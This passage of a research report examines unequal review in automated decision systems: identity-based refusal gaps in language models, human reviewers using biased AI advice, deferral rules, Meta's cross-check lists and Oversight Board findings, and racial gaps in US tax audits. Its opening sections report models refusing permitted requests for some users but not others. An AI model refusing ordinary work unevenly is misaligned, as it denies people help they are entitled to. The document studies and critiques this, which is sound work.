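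The company may want some of these refusals. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion, and a specification could reasonably bar a model from rating political statements on a five-point scale. But such a rule would apply to every user, and the model refused some users questions that it answered for others.

Counting refusals can also hide a difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often wrote an overview of the issue without giving the requested rating. Even after repeated attempts, it gave no usable rating in 47% of cases for conservative users, compared with 37% for liberal users.

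In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused to complete a survey on abortion stigma for 8.1% of white personas and 75.0% of personas in the "Other" race category. None of the other models in the study refused. The personas also differed in age, education and religion, so race may not explain the whole gap.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, argue that researchers have overestimated the effect of identity. They tested 16 open-weight models with 15 personas on three tasks, using nine wordings of each prompt. The prompts told the model to adopt the identity rather than describing the user. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, the wrongful refusal rate ranged from 87.36% for Llama 2 13B to zero for Qwen2.5 32B. The rate varied much less by persona. Averaged across models, it was 14.67% for a Black persona,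 12.34% for a white one and 4.24% for an able-bodied one.

Newer Llama and Qwen models had almost stopped refusing, whatever the persona, although Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma did. Model and task probably do usually matter more than identity. But Claude Haiku 5.5, which is much newer than any of these models, still had a nine-point gap between conservatives and liberals, so the problem does not simply disappear as models improve.

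Many audits vary who a request is about but not who makes it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused requests targeting Jews and Muslims most often and those targeting Taoists least often. Such differences can still lead to unequal treatment of users, because people write about their own communities. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B refusing the prompt "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."

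Small gaps in these audits may not reflect discrimination. Some groups appear more often in toxic prompts, which models have good reason to refuse. After adjusting for this, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found gaps of at most 1.16% in Llama 3 8B and 2.16% in Teuken, a European model. Chance can also produce gaps when an auditor tries only a few requests. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent each photo-editing request to two AI systems five times. Requests with the word "gay" led to more refusals than those with "straight", but GPT also sometimes refused and sometimes accepted the same request.

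### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

Auditors can study flags without a company's help. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), for example, analysed over five million queries to five commercial moderation services without access to their inner workings. To study reviewers, researchers have to recruit people and give them decisions to make.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a controlled experiment in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender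 and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the "fair" models used neither.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Some decided alone, some with the fair AI's recommendations and some with the generic AI's. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

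The professionals followed the two AIs equally closely. Those who decided without an AI favoured women, those who used the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Their own preferences influenced their choices just as much with an AI as without one, so they seem to have added some of the AI's bias to their own.

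The researchers later interviewed 13 participants, who said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. This lack of feedback is a version of the selective labels problem, and it gives reviewers little chance to improve.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because the experiment had no condition in which the AI decided alone. The professionals departed from the generic AI so often that their choices may well have been less discriminatory than the AI's would have been, so someone facing an automated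 penalty could still be better off with a biased reviewer than with none.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

In the experiment above, the AI made a recommendation in every case. The legal analysis by Sargeant and colleagues, introduced earlier, concerns a rule that leaves only the uncertain cases to people, who decide them unaided. It measures uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives an outcome probability p, the entropy is

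H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the model is certain. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, a person would decide every case with p between about 32% and 68%.

In their second example, a model predicts reoffending, and judges might more often sentence women and ethnic minorities without its help. Sargeant and colleagues think that showing every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, is easier to defend in law because everyone goes through the same process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could use COMPAS scores at sentencing only if written warnings accompanied them, but Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate such tools and tend to be influenced by a score once they have seen it.

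An older experiment gives some idea of how much the choice of track could matter. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 online workers each estimate how likely 50 real defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. The researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do. Participants made their own estimate, and some then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs. The conditions differed in when the algorithm's advice appeared:

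| When participants saw the advice | False positive rate | False negative rate | Racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.6% | 36.3% | 0.094 |
| Always | 38.0% | 41.8% | 0.152 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 39.4% | 43.6% | 0.102 |
| When a second model expected it to help | 22.9% | 51.4% | 0.145 |

A false positive here is a defendant who kept the terms but whom the participant rated as high risk. The last column combines the differences between Black and white defendants in both error rates, and a higher number means harsher treatment of Black defendants.

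A defendant who would have kept the terms had a 53% chance of a high-risk rating from people working alone, and a 23% chance from people who saw advice when a model expected it to help. A routing rule that sent one group to unaided reviewers more often could therefore produce many more false positives in that group, although it would also miss fewer real violations. This supports the worry about two tracks. But people who never saw the algorithm, though less accurate overall than those who did, showed the lowest racial disparity, and the algorithm alone showed the highest.

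The way an organisation provides advice also changes how people use it. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate adopted it exactly in 30.5% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 73.5% for those who saw it only when it seemed likely to help. Noti and Chen suggest that people get used to constant advice and start to discount it. However, their participants were not judges, and both unaided and advised participants saw a general mix of defendants. Under a deferral rule, the unaided cases would be the ones that are hard for the model, and they might be hard for people too.

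### How the mix of cases affects reviewers

The way a system selects cases can make reviewers less accurate even if they see no advice, as in the experiment by Pesenti and colleagues described earlier. Each participant sorted 150 galaxy images that a deferral algorithm had picked for a person to judge into "smooth" and "non-smooth". The proportion of smooth images was 90% for one group, 50% for another, and 10% for a third. People correctly identified 62% of the smooth images when most of their images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when few were.

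Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their judgement after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the unbalanced queues, participants who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because accuracy did not fall as the session went on.

A ten-point difference would matter in moderation. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2% of a group's rule-following posts and reviewers checked every flag, a fall in c from 72% to 62% would raise the group's false positive rate from 0.56% to 0.76%. The group would lose about a third more rule-following posts, even though the classifier and the amount of review stayed the same.

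But sorting galaxies requires no expertise, and participants had no feedback. Research on trained airport screeners and on breast cancer screening has found the opposite pattern, in which people miss the rare target. A moderator whose queue consists mostly of wrongful flags might therefore overlook the occasional real violation, instead of misjudging the harmless majority. Either way, an organisation should measure reviewers' accuracy on the queues they actually review, since results from a balanced test could be misleading.

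### When reviewers cannot reach every case

Too few reviewers can mean that cases get worse reviews or no review at all. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, separated these two problems in the simulation mentioned earlier of hospital triage after a disaster. Each pair of patients had identical injuries but differed in one characteristic, such as nationality or religion, so unequal outcomes within a pair counted as bias. AI agents assessed the patients, allocated beds and audited the allocations. All used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model. Dividing the work among agents did not measurably reduce bias, which affected 6.1% of pairs, compared with 6.9% when one agent did everything.

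With unlimited capacity, the auditors reviewed every biased case and recognised the bias in 81.6% of them. Overloaded auditors reviewed 65.6% of the biased cases and recognised the bias in 85.7% of those, so they caught 56.2% overall. In the terms of the last section, overload reduced r but not c.

The riskiest-first ordering that raised coverage to 91.7% prioritized decisions that denied a bed or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected characteristic. It also raised the share of biased cases the auditors caught to 79.2%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Only 70 pairs in the multi-agent condition had biased outcomes, so each of these percentages is based on a few dozen cases. The ordering also depends partly on the allocator mentioning the characteristic that influenced it, which a biased decision-maker may not do.

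Better ordering had an even larger effect in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, the source of the earlier figure of 55% of harmed candidates found in 5% of decisions. That figure comes from American census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for advancing to the next stage of hiring. A second test used criminal-risk records from COMPAS, so the data are real but none come from hiring. The author also trained the scoring model that the study audits.

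The bias measure compares each person's score with the score the model would give if they belonged to the advantaged groups. People count as harmed if that change would turn their rejection into an acceptance, which was true of 0.9% of the 14,653 census test cases, or about 130. Reviewing the top 5%, roughly 730 cases, finds about 70 of these people. A company could find half of the harmed people by reviewing only the top 1% of cases, but it would have to review 34% to find 80% of them and 54% to find 90%.

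These results are partly built into the method, because the same calculation ranks the cases and determines who counts as harmed. The method can also miss bias that works through apparently legitimate criteria such as education and working hours. Correcting every decision it flagged raised women's acceptance rate from 8% of men's to 45%, still far below the 80% that American employment guidelines use as a rule of thumb. No human reviewers took part, so the study in effect assumes that reviewers recognise every harmed candidate they see. If they recognised only 80%, reviewing the top 5% would help 44% of harmed candidates instead of 55%.

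### From the laboratory to a company's staff

The people and queues in these experiments differ from a real company's in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The Joint Research Centre's professionals each made 12 choices in an online exercise, while a moderator may work on one kind of case for months and know it well. But a moderator may also have quotas and a manager who dislikes reversals. That pressure might make people careless, whereas Arslan's language models did not become careless.

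Audits of flags have a different weakness, because they don't measure what happens in human review. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one group's posts twice as often as another's. If reviewers check all of the first group's flags and clear half of the wrongful ones, and nobody reviews the second group's, both groups end up with the same false positive rate. If the second group gets this review instead, the first group's final rate is four times the second's. An outside auditor would see the same flags in both cases. An auditor using one account also sees only how the system treats that account's tier, so finding out which group's flags were reviewed usually requires the company's internal records.

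## Platform records of Meta's cross-check lists

The fullest internal records of unequal protective review concern Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, about *cross-check*, a programme that gave prominent users extra review. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice, and the Board published its opinion in December 2022. The Board had asked Meta 74 questions, of which Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partly and five not at all. Meta supplied most of the figures below, and the Board couldn't check them against the lists because Meta refused to hand those over.

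### How a post moves through cross-check

Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* dates the programme to 2013. Employees listed accounts where they thought a wrongful removal would be especially risky, and until September 2020 most of the company's staff could add a name. By October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups. In 2021 Meta began building a second route, the general queue, which has been open to any user's post since early 2022.

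Suppose the actor in the opening example is on a list. After the first flag, the photograph stays up and can go through as many as five reviews, counting the flag itself:

1. A classifier or a moderator judges that the post breaks the rules.
2. A regional "market team" of employees and contractors, who know the local language and context, looks at the post.
3. If the market team agrees that it breaks the rules, the Early Response Team looks at it. These staff can apply exceptions that ordinary moderators can't, such as the one for newsworthy posts, and they are the first people who can authorise a penalty.
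4. The Early Response Team may bring in policy specialists and the legal, communications and public policy teams.
5. In rare cases, senior executives decide.

People can like and share the post during review. Any reviewer who finds no violation ends the process, but a market team reviewer who finds one can only pass the post on. This repeated review favours the person who posted. In the worked example earlier, reviewers cleared 80% of the wrongful flags they saw and mistakenly cleared 10% of the correct ones. If two such reviewers had to agree before a post came down, and their mistakes were independent, they would clear 96% of wrongful flags and 19% of correct ones. The false positive rate for listed accounts would fall from 0.4% to 0.08%, while the share of violations left up would rise from 19% to about 27%. The real effect is probably smaller, because the Early Response Team relies on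 the market team's translations and notes and so may repeat its mistakes.

A program called the cross-check ranker scores flagged posts from unlisted accounts, such as the teacher's photograph, based on how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the flag is to be wrong, how many people will probably see the post, and who posted it. If the score is low, Meta applies the penalty immediately. If it is high, Meta suspends the penalty and puts the post in the general queue. Market teams turn to this queue only after they have dealt with listed accounts, although outside contractors also review some of it. If the photograph enters the queue and nobody reviews it within two to four days, Meta removes it.

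| | Listed accounts | General queue |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts qualify | Any flagged post from an account on a list | Flagged posts that the ranker scores highly |
| Review before a penalty | Guaranteed | Only if staff have time |
| If nobody has reviewed the post | It stays up | Meta applies the penalty after two to four days |
| Reviewers who can apply every exception | Guaranteed before any penalty | Only if they have time to spare |
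| Overturn rate, 2021–2022 | 30–90%, depending on the period | About 80%, later about 70% |

A shortage of reviewers therefore protects listed users and hurts everyone else. The Oversight Board found that both review routes regularly received more posts than Meta had staff to review. It blamed Meta, which had chosen to guarantee review only for users on the lists.

A post that times out of the general queue benefits little from cross-check, because Meta removes it even if it follows the rules. The delay preserves some of the post's audience, since Meta says people mostly view posts while they are fresh, but the removal can still count as a strike against the account, and enough strikes lead to a suspension. If the post does break the rules, the delay lets people see it for days longer.

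### Technical corrections

Some accounts can avoid certain penalties without any review. Before a flagged post enters cross-check, a program checks whether a "technical correction" applies, which automatically cancels a specific penalty for a specific account. Meta told the Board it applied about a thousand of these a day. It first said they mostly concerned spam and impersonation, and later said four were active as of September 2022.

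In its reply to the Board, Meta gave the example of reputable publishers that post so often that the spam classifier misclassifies them as spammers. Applying a correction to such an account for that one rule reduces the false positive rate to almost zero. It also raises the false negative rate to almost 100%, because the system ignores nearly every flag, right or wrong. This tradeoff is reasonable for a newspaper and a spam rule, but it would be terrible for a rule against threats of violence.

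Meta acknowledged that different teams had in the past applied different corrections to the same account, which each seemed narrow but together exempted it from many kinds of enforcement. According to the company, nobody had planned this or was in charge of preventing it.

### Who was on the lists

The lists had six categories: government and civic figures; people involved in major world events; media organisations, businesses and creators; accounts that Meta had often penalised wrongly; accounts where a mistake could bring legal trouble; and accounts whose posts were already under review. Within these categories, Meta considered the seniority of the executive who would have to resolve a mistake. The top tag, "extremely high severity", meant that a complaint might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer.

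Some people could get onto Meta's cross-check lists more easily than others. A dedicated team made sure that the lists included all eligible government bodies and officials, and businesses could qualify partly through the revenue they brought in. Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders, and relied on staff with local knowledge to think of them. The Oversight Board suspected that the people who most needed protection were the least likely to get it, because someone would have to seek them out, but it could not confirm this. After almost five months, Meta gave the Board a version of the list without names, which included only details such as each account's country, language and type. For a quarter of the listed Instagram accounts, it did not give a specific country or language.

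Posts from the United States and Canada made up 42% of the content in list review, although those countries had only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. Per user, they had about seven times as much list review as the rest of the world. Inclusion on the lists explains only part of the difference, since the two countries had 20% of the listed entities. On average, a listed entity there had nearly three times as many posts sent to review as one elsewhere, perhaps because it posted more or because Meta's classifiers detect more in English.

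The Board noted that Meta's revenue per person in the United States and Canada was about three times that in Europe and 12 times that in Asia-Pacific. This fits the Board's view that commercial motives shaped the programme. But large American accounts also have international audiences, so a company that only wanted to protect widely read posts would also have favoured these accounts to some extent.

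### How long review took

Meta wanted the market teams to decide within 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was. A final decision on a listed account's post took more than five days on average. It took about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait in the records was 222 days.

These delays mostly benefit the listed user, at the expense of anyone the post harms. After an incitement to violence has circulated for seventeen days in a country at war, most of the people who would ever see it will have seen it. Meta replied that the longest delays were for posts it had rated low in severity. It ranked suspected hate speech ahead of spam, for example. That would make the average less alarming, though the Board pointed out that some serious violations were also delayed.

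### What the overturn rates imply

In the general queue, reviewers reversed about 80% of the flags they checked in February 2022 and about 70% between March and May. The ranker is designed to select posts whose flags look doubtful, so these rates do not show that most of Meta's flags were wrong. It is more worrying that Meta penalised posts in the same queue that nobody reviewed, even though the ranker had selected them too.

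If the unreviewed posts were like the reviewed ones, seven or eight in ten of these penalties were wrongful. The true share is probably lower, because reviewers are supposed to start with the posts ranked highest by the ranker. At half the reviewed rate, 350 to 400 of every thousand posts that timed out would have been wrongly penalised. The Oversight Board thought it "highly likely" that Meta was penalising a significant number of posts that its ranker had identified as probable mistakes.

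For listed accounts, the overturn rate varied between 30% and 90% over about a year. When the rate was 90%, list review mostly protected posts that followed the rules, but when it was 30%, seven in ten of the posts it kept online for days broke them.

Meta told the Board that it wanted a high overturn rate, since a low one would mean it was checking the wrong posts. By that measure, Meta should have prioritized the general queue, which had the more consistently high rate but got only the reviewers' leftover time. In a month when the rate was 30% for the lists and 70% for the general queue, moving a hundred reviews to the general queue would have reversed about 40 more flags. The best argument against this is that a mistake on a very large account affects more readers. Meta could have tested that argument by counting the views at stake in each queue.

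According to Meta, about 0.01% of flagged content reached, through cross-check, the staff who could apply every exception. Meta was then making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules each day, so roughly 10,000 posts a day reached those staff. The rest included a lot of spam and other material that no exception would have saved, so the figure exaggerates how many people were disadvantaged. But a local reporter whose violent photograph needed the newsworthiness exception had very little chance of getting it, while a newspaper on the cross-check list was certain to have someone consider it for the same photograph.

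### The Neymar case

The best-known failure of cross-check review involved Neymar, the Brazilian footballer, who had more than 100 million followers. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, he posted intimate images of another person on Facebook and Instagram without their consent. The *Guardian* reported that the video stayed up for more than a day and that, according to an internal review, it was viewed 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta blamed a backlog in the review queue.

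Nobody seems to have found the case difficult. The images clearly broke the rules, and Meta eventually took them down. The case would therefore count as a success under a measure of accuracy based on final decisions, although almost all of the harm happened before the decision. The false negative rate in the earlier formulas has the same limitation, since it doesn't include how long a violation stays online.

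The case also casts doubt on Meta's assurance that it reviewed the most dangerous posts first. The Oversight Board found it hard to see how such a serious violation, with such a large audience, would not have reached the front of any sensibly ordered queue.

The penalty was also unusual. Meta normally disables the account of someone who posts such images, but it told the Board that it had only removed Neymar's content. It later announced a deal for Neymar to stream video games exclusively on Facebook. The records don't show that the deal, or the prospect of one, influenced the penalty. The Board asked whether listed accounts generally received lighter penalties, and Meta said it had no statistically significant data and knew of no research on the question. One case that became public through a whistleblower can't show how often this happened, but it shows that being on a list could affect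 the punishment as well as the chance of a mistake.

### Meta's defence and the missing accuracy data

Meta's main argument was that some mistakes matter more than others. It said it had removed reports by journalists in conflict zones because it mistook their coverage of banned organisations for support. It had also removed posts by people who had received hateful messages and shared them to condemn them, and photographs of breast reconstruction after cancer. Its officials told the Board that without list review, mistakes could interrupt the flow of information during a natural disaster or a political crisis. Meta also said that governments and organised groups try to silence dissidents by mass-reporting their posts, and that extra review protects against this.

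These are good reasons for protective review, and the Board agreed with them, but it objected that they did not describe the programme Meta was running. Meta was also open about its commercial aims, which included avoiding "negative experiences" for business partners and their followers. Meta said it generally considered preventing wrongful removals more important than limiting views of rule-breaking posts, because of "the perception of censorship". A business can reasonably want to keep its partners happy, but the Board thought Meta should not then present the whole system as protecting human rights.

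The Oversight Board received no information showing that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more or less accurate than its ordinary ones. Meta relied on the overturn rate, which cannot show this (see the section on error rates). It counts a reversal the same way whether the reviewer correctly applied an exception or was afraid of upsetting a government minister. Some of the reversals were mistakes, because Meta's own research found that rule-breaking posts received extra views under cross-check for two reasons, delay and "incorrect overturns".

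Meta could have run a fairly simple test of whether a user's identity swayed its reviewers. It could have removed the account names from a sample of finished cases and asked experienced reviewers to decide them again. If they reversed far fewer decisions than the first reviewers had, that would suggest that the user's identity had swayed the first group. The test would be imperfect, because some posts reveal who wrote them and context sometimes depends on the speaker, but it would have been much more informative than the overturn rate.

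### The recommendations and Meta's answers

The Board's 32 recommendations left the lists in place but aimed to change who was on them, what happened to content awaiting review, and what the public could find out. The Board asked Meta to put people whose speech matters for human rights or public debate in a separate review stream from commercial partners, so that the two groups no longer competed for the same reviewers. It also asked Meta to stop protecting commercial accounts that often broke the rules, to hide or remove the most serious suspected violations while review continued, and to consider reserving some of its most qualified reviewers for the general queue.

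Meta replied in March 2023. It agreed to carry out 11 recommendations fully and 15 in part, said it would assess one more, and refused five. Three of the refusals would have left the public better able to see how the lists work:

- Meta would not put a public mark on the accounts of politicians, business partners, media organisations and other commercially important figures on the lists.
- It would not tell people who reported a post from such an account that special procedures applied.
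- It would not publish how many views rule-breaking posts gathered while they waited for review.

Meta also refused to let users apply for a place on the lists or to require listed users to sign an extra commitment to follow the rules. It rejected the commitment partly because it considered informing some users about policy changes more actively than others to be preferential treatment.

Meta argued that hackers would target publicly marked accounts and that users who knew they had protection might abuse it. The Board had anticipated the first concern and proposed better account security. Its proposal also let human rights defenders and others at risk choose whether to be marked. The hacking argument is strong for a dissident in hiding but weaker for a head of government or a global brand, since anyone would already guess that they are on a list. The worry about abuse is more serious, though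 listed users can presumably infer that they have protection, even without a mark, after several of their flagged posts stay up.

Meta objected to applications, saying that fraudsters and unqualified people would swamp the process. It offered instead to work with civil society organisations to find suitable candidates. This is cheaper, but it favours people whom these organisations already know. Users can ask to be left off the lists, but Meta won't tell them whether they were on one or whether it has removed them.

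Meta also refused parts of some recommendations it had partly accepted. The Board had learned that a single employee could add an account to a list, and it wanted a second person from a different team to approve each addition. Meta said this would take staff away from urgent work and offered regular audits instead. It also declined to remove accounts just because they often broke the rules, promising only to audit them sooner, because an account with past violations could still be at high risk of a damaging mistake. That is true, but by this reasoning a persistent rule-breaker could keep the protection indefinitely.

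The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* says that Meta had already cut its list of technical corrections by 55% and cleared the backlog for listed accounts. Resolution time fell by 96% for 90% of the cases that arose in the first half of 2023, compared with the second half of 2022. With a reduction that large, a case that once took five days would take about five hours. The faster resolution probably prevented much more harm than any change to who was on the lists. However, the figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which would include waits like the 222-day one.

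### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Meta still runs the lists. In April 2024 it renamed list review from Early Response Secondary Review to Sensitive Entity Secondary Review, while the general queue remained General Secondary Review. Meta's update for the second half of 2024 describes a standard process that lets its human rights and stakeholder teams nominate accounts at any time. Meta says that by the end of 2025 regional staff could also nominate people before politically important local events and flag persistent rule-breakers for removal. These changes address the Board's complaint that nobody was looking systematically for vulnerable users, though Meta has not said how many such users it has added.

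Meta's progress report for the second half of 2025 still listed ten of the recommendations, of which it considered two complete:

| What the Board asked for | Meta's answer in 2023 | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate human rights and business lists | Partly | Assessing whether it is feasible |
| Clear public criteria for the lists | Partly | Partly, in progress |
| Independent specialist teams to choose members | Partly | Partly, in progress |
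| More than one employee to approve each addition | Partly | Partly, in progress |
| Audits at least once a year | Partly | Partly, complete |
| Staff who can apply every exception to review posts important for human rights | Fully | Partly, in progress |
| Use data on often-penalised accounts to reduce mistakes for everyone | Fully | Fully, in progress |
| Use overturn rates to decide how fast to act | Partly | Partly, complete |
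| Regular reviews of the slowest and most prominent cases | Fully | Fully, in progress |
| Annual public figures on cross-check | Partly | Partly, in progress |

Meta was promising less than it had in 2023 on two of these, the separation of human rights lists from business lists and the guarantee that fully empowered staff would review posts important for human rights. Both bear directly on the Board's central criticism. The two completed items concern audits and the use of overturn rates, and Meta could adopt both without changing who gets priority.

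Review for other users may have improved more. In *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2025) writes for Meta that the cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how they could cover more users. One result was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority. The number of reviewers depends on things like how fast a post is spreading and how much harm it could do. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* describes this work as part of carrying out the Board's opinion.

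If three reviewers have the same error rates as before and make independent mistakes, a majority vote would clear about 90% of wrongful flags and only 3% of correct ones. Both kinds of error would be lower than with a single reviewer, whereas the one-sided process for listed accounts reduces wrongful removals by leaving more violations up. But because the system uses views and virality as factors, people with large audiences will probably still get more reviews than people with small ones. It also applies only to cases that reach a human reviewer.

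Meta's wider changes of January 2025 complicate any comparison with the Board's figures. The company announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and rely less on automated detection for minor violations. It later described a "company-wide shift away from automated detection in favor of user reports". In the earlier formulas, this should lower both f, the share of rule-following posts that Meta flags, and t, the share of violations that it catches. A smaller f narrows the absolute gap between listed and ordinary users, even if Meta leaves the lists unchanged.

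People can organise to report someone they dislike. Relying on user reports might therefore mean fewer wrongly flagged posts for the average user but more for an activist with determined opponents. Protective review would then matter more for that activist, which strengthens Brito Cruz and colleagues' case for giving such people priority. In April 2025 the Board urged Meta to examine whether its changes could have "uneven consequences globally", especially in countries in crisis, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

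Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) has since put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta says this rate held steady in the last quarter of 2025, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. Because almost all posts follow the rules, the figure is close to a platform-wide false positive rate, and it is low. But users produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments a quarter, so the stated limit would allow hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. The figure also doesn't show what share of removals are wrong.

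This figure's main shortcoming for studying unequal review is that it combines all users. An average below 0.1% could result from equal error rates, or from listed users having almost no wrongful removals while speakers of some languages have many times the average. Meta reported in March 2026 that its systems could now calculate the measures of wrongful removal that the Board had requested for cross-check. It planned to finish validating them that year and then decide how to share the main ones. It was also still working on a measure of how long rule-breaking posts spend at each stage of review, more than three years after the Board had drawn attention to the delays.

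### Lists at other platforms

Twitter, now X, introduced a more open form of special treatment in June 2019. When a politician or government official broke its rules, staff could leave the post up behind a notice if they judged that the public had an interest in seeing it. The policy covered only verified accounts with more than 100,000 followers, and Twitter limited how widely it recommended such posts. Readers could therefore see who qualified and when the company had made an exception, which is roughly what Meta's critics wanted from public marking. But the follower threshold helped established politicians and excluded lesser-known challengers.

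TikTok's arrangements, like Meta's, became public through a leak. In 2022, *Forbes* reported from recordings of internal meetings that the company moderated posts by some of its most popular creators separately and more leniently. Neither Twitter's policy nor the TikTok recordings came with figures on review times or reversals like those Meta gave the Board, so it isn't possible to say whether Meta treated its users more unequally than its competitors or was just investigated more thoroughly.

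## Tax and welfare-fraud checks with known outcomes

Meta's records show how often its reviewers reversed a flag, but not how many rule-following posts Meta removed from each group of users. Some tax agencies can answer the equivalent question because they also audit some taxpayers at random, which lets them estimate each group's true rate of violations.

Random checks are expensive, and they burden people whom nobody suspects. From 2010 to 2014, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, examined about 13,500 to 15,500 randomly chosen returns a year, almost line by line. These made up about 2% of its audits. A platform could run similar checks more cheaply by having staff judge random posts without troubling the people who wrote them. But platforms and AI companies rarely publish the results of random checks by group.

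### Measuring the racial gap in US tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 or so ordinary, non-random audits that followed. They also used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so they had to infer it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. The method starts with the share of Americans who are Black and updates it using Bayes' rule:

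P(Black | names, place) ∝ P(first name | Black) · P(surname | Black) · P(place | Black) · P(Black).

The researchers did the same for non-Black people, then scaled the two numbers to add up to 1, which gave each taxpayer a probability of being Black. The formula assumes that names and places are unrelated among people of the same race. This isn't quite true, but the results barely changed when the researchers used place alone.

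They then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first divides each return between the groups, so a return with a 70% probability of coming from a Black taxpayer counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The resulting audit rates are 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. This method probably understates the gap, because it counts some audits of Black taxpayers toward the other group. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black, then compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. The resulting gap is 1.34 percentage points, instead of 0.81 with the first method. This probably overstates the gap, because names and neighbourhoods also reflect things like income, which can affect audits among people of the same race.

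The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates. To check this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race, and found that the errors ran in the expected directions. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Elzayn and colleagues give the same range in the 2025 *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version.

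Around 70% of the gap came from differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that can exceed the tax they owe. By the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. About a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audited claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. These shares depend on the way of dividing the gap, and other reasonable approaches attribute anywhere from 32% to 83% of it to the differences in audit rates among claimants.

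The IRS chose most of these cases with an automated system that did not use race. It did most of the audits by post, and about two thirds of them before it paid the refund. A family could therefore wait months for money it was entitled to, and someone who didn't answer the letters usually lost the credit.

### Why the choice of target mattered

Black claimants might simply have underreported more tax. Ordinary audits can't settle this, because of selective labels, but the random audits can. For people of a given race who underreported by a given amount,

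P(audit | race, amount) = P(amount | audited, race) · P(audit | race) / P(amount | race).

The random audits supply the last term, the share of the whole group that underreported by that amount. If 10% of a group underreported by some amount but 20% of its audited members did, the IRS audited those people at twice the group's average rate. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants tended to underreport more, but that the IRS audited them more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting, including zero.

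Much of the gap seems to have come from the kind of error the IRS looked for. Its main selection system was designed to find people who overclaimed *refundable credits*, which the government pays out even when someone owes no tax. The IRS could instead have looked for all underreported tax. Elzayn and colleagues simulated both approaches on the randomly audited returns, each time selecting the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for EITC claimants. They ranked the returns first by the true amounts, which no agency could know beforehand, and then by a model's predictions.

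| Returns ranked by | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

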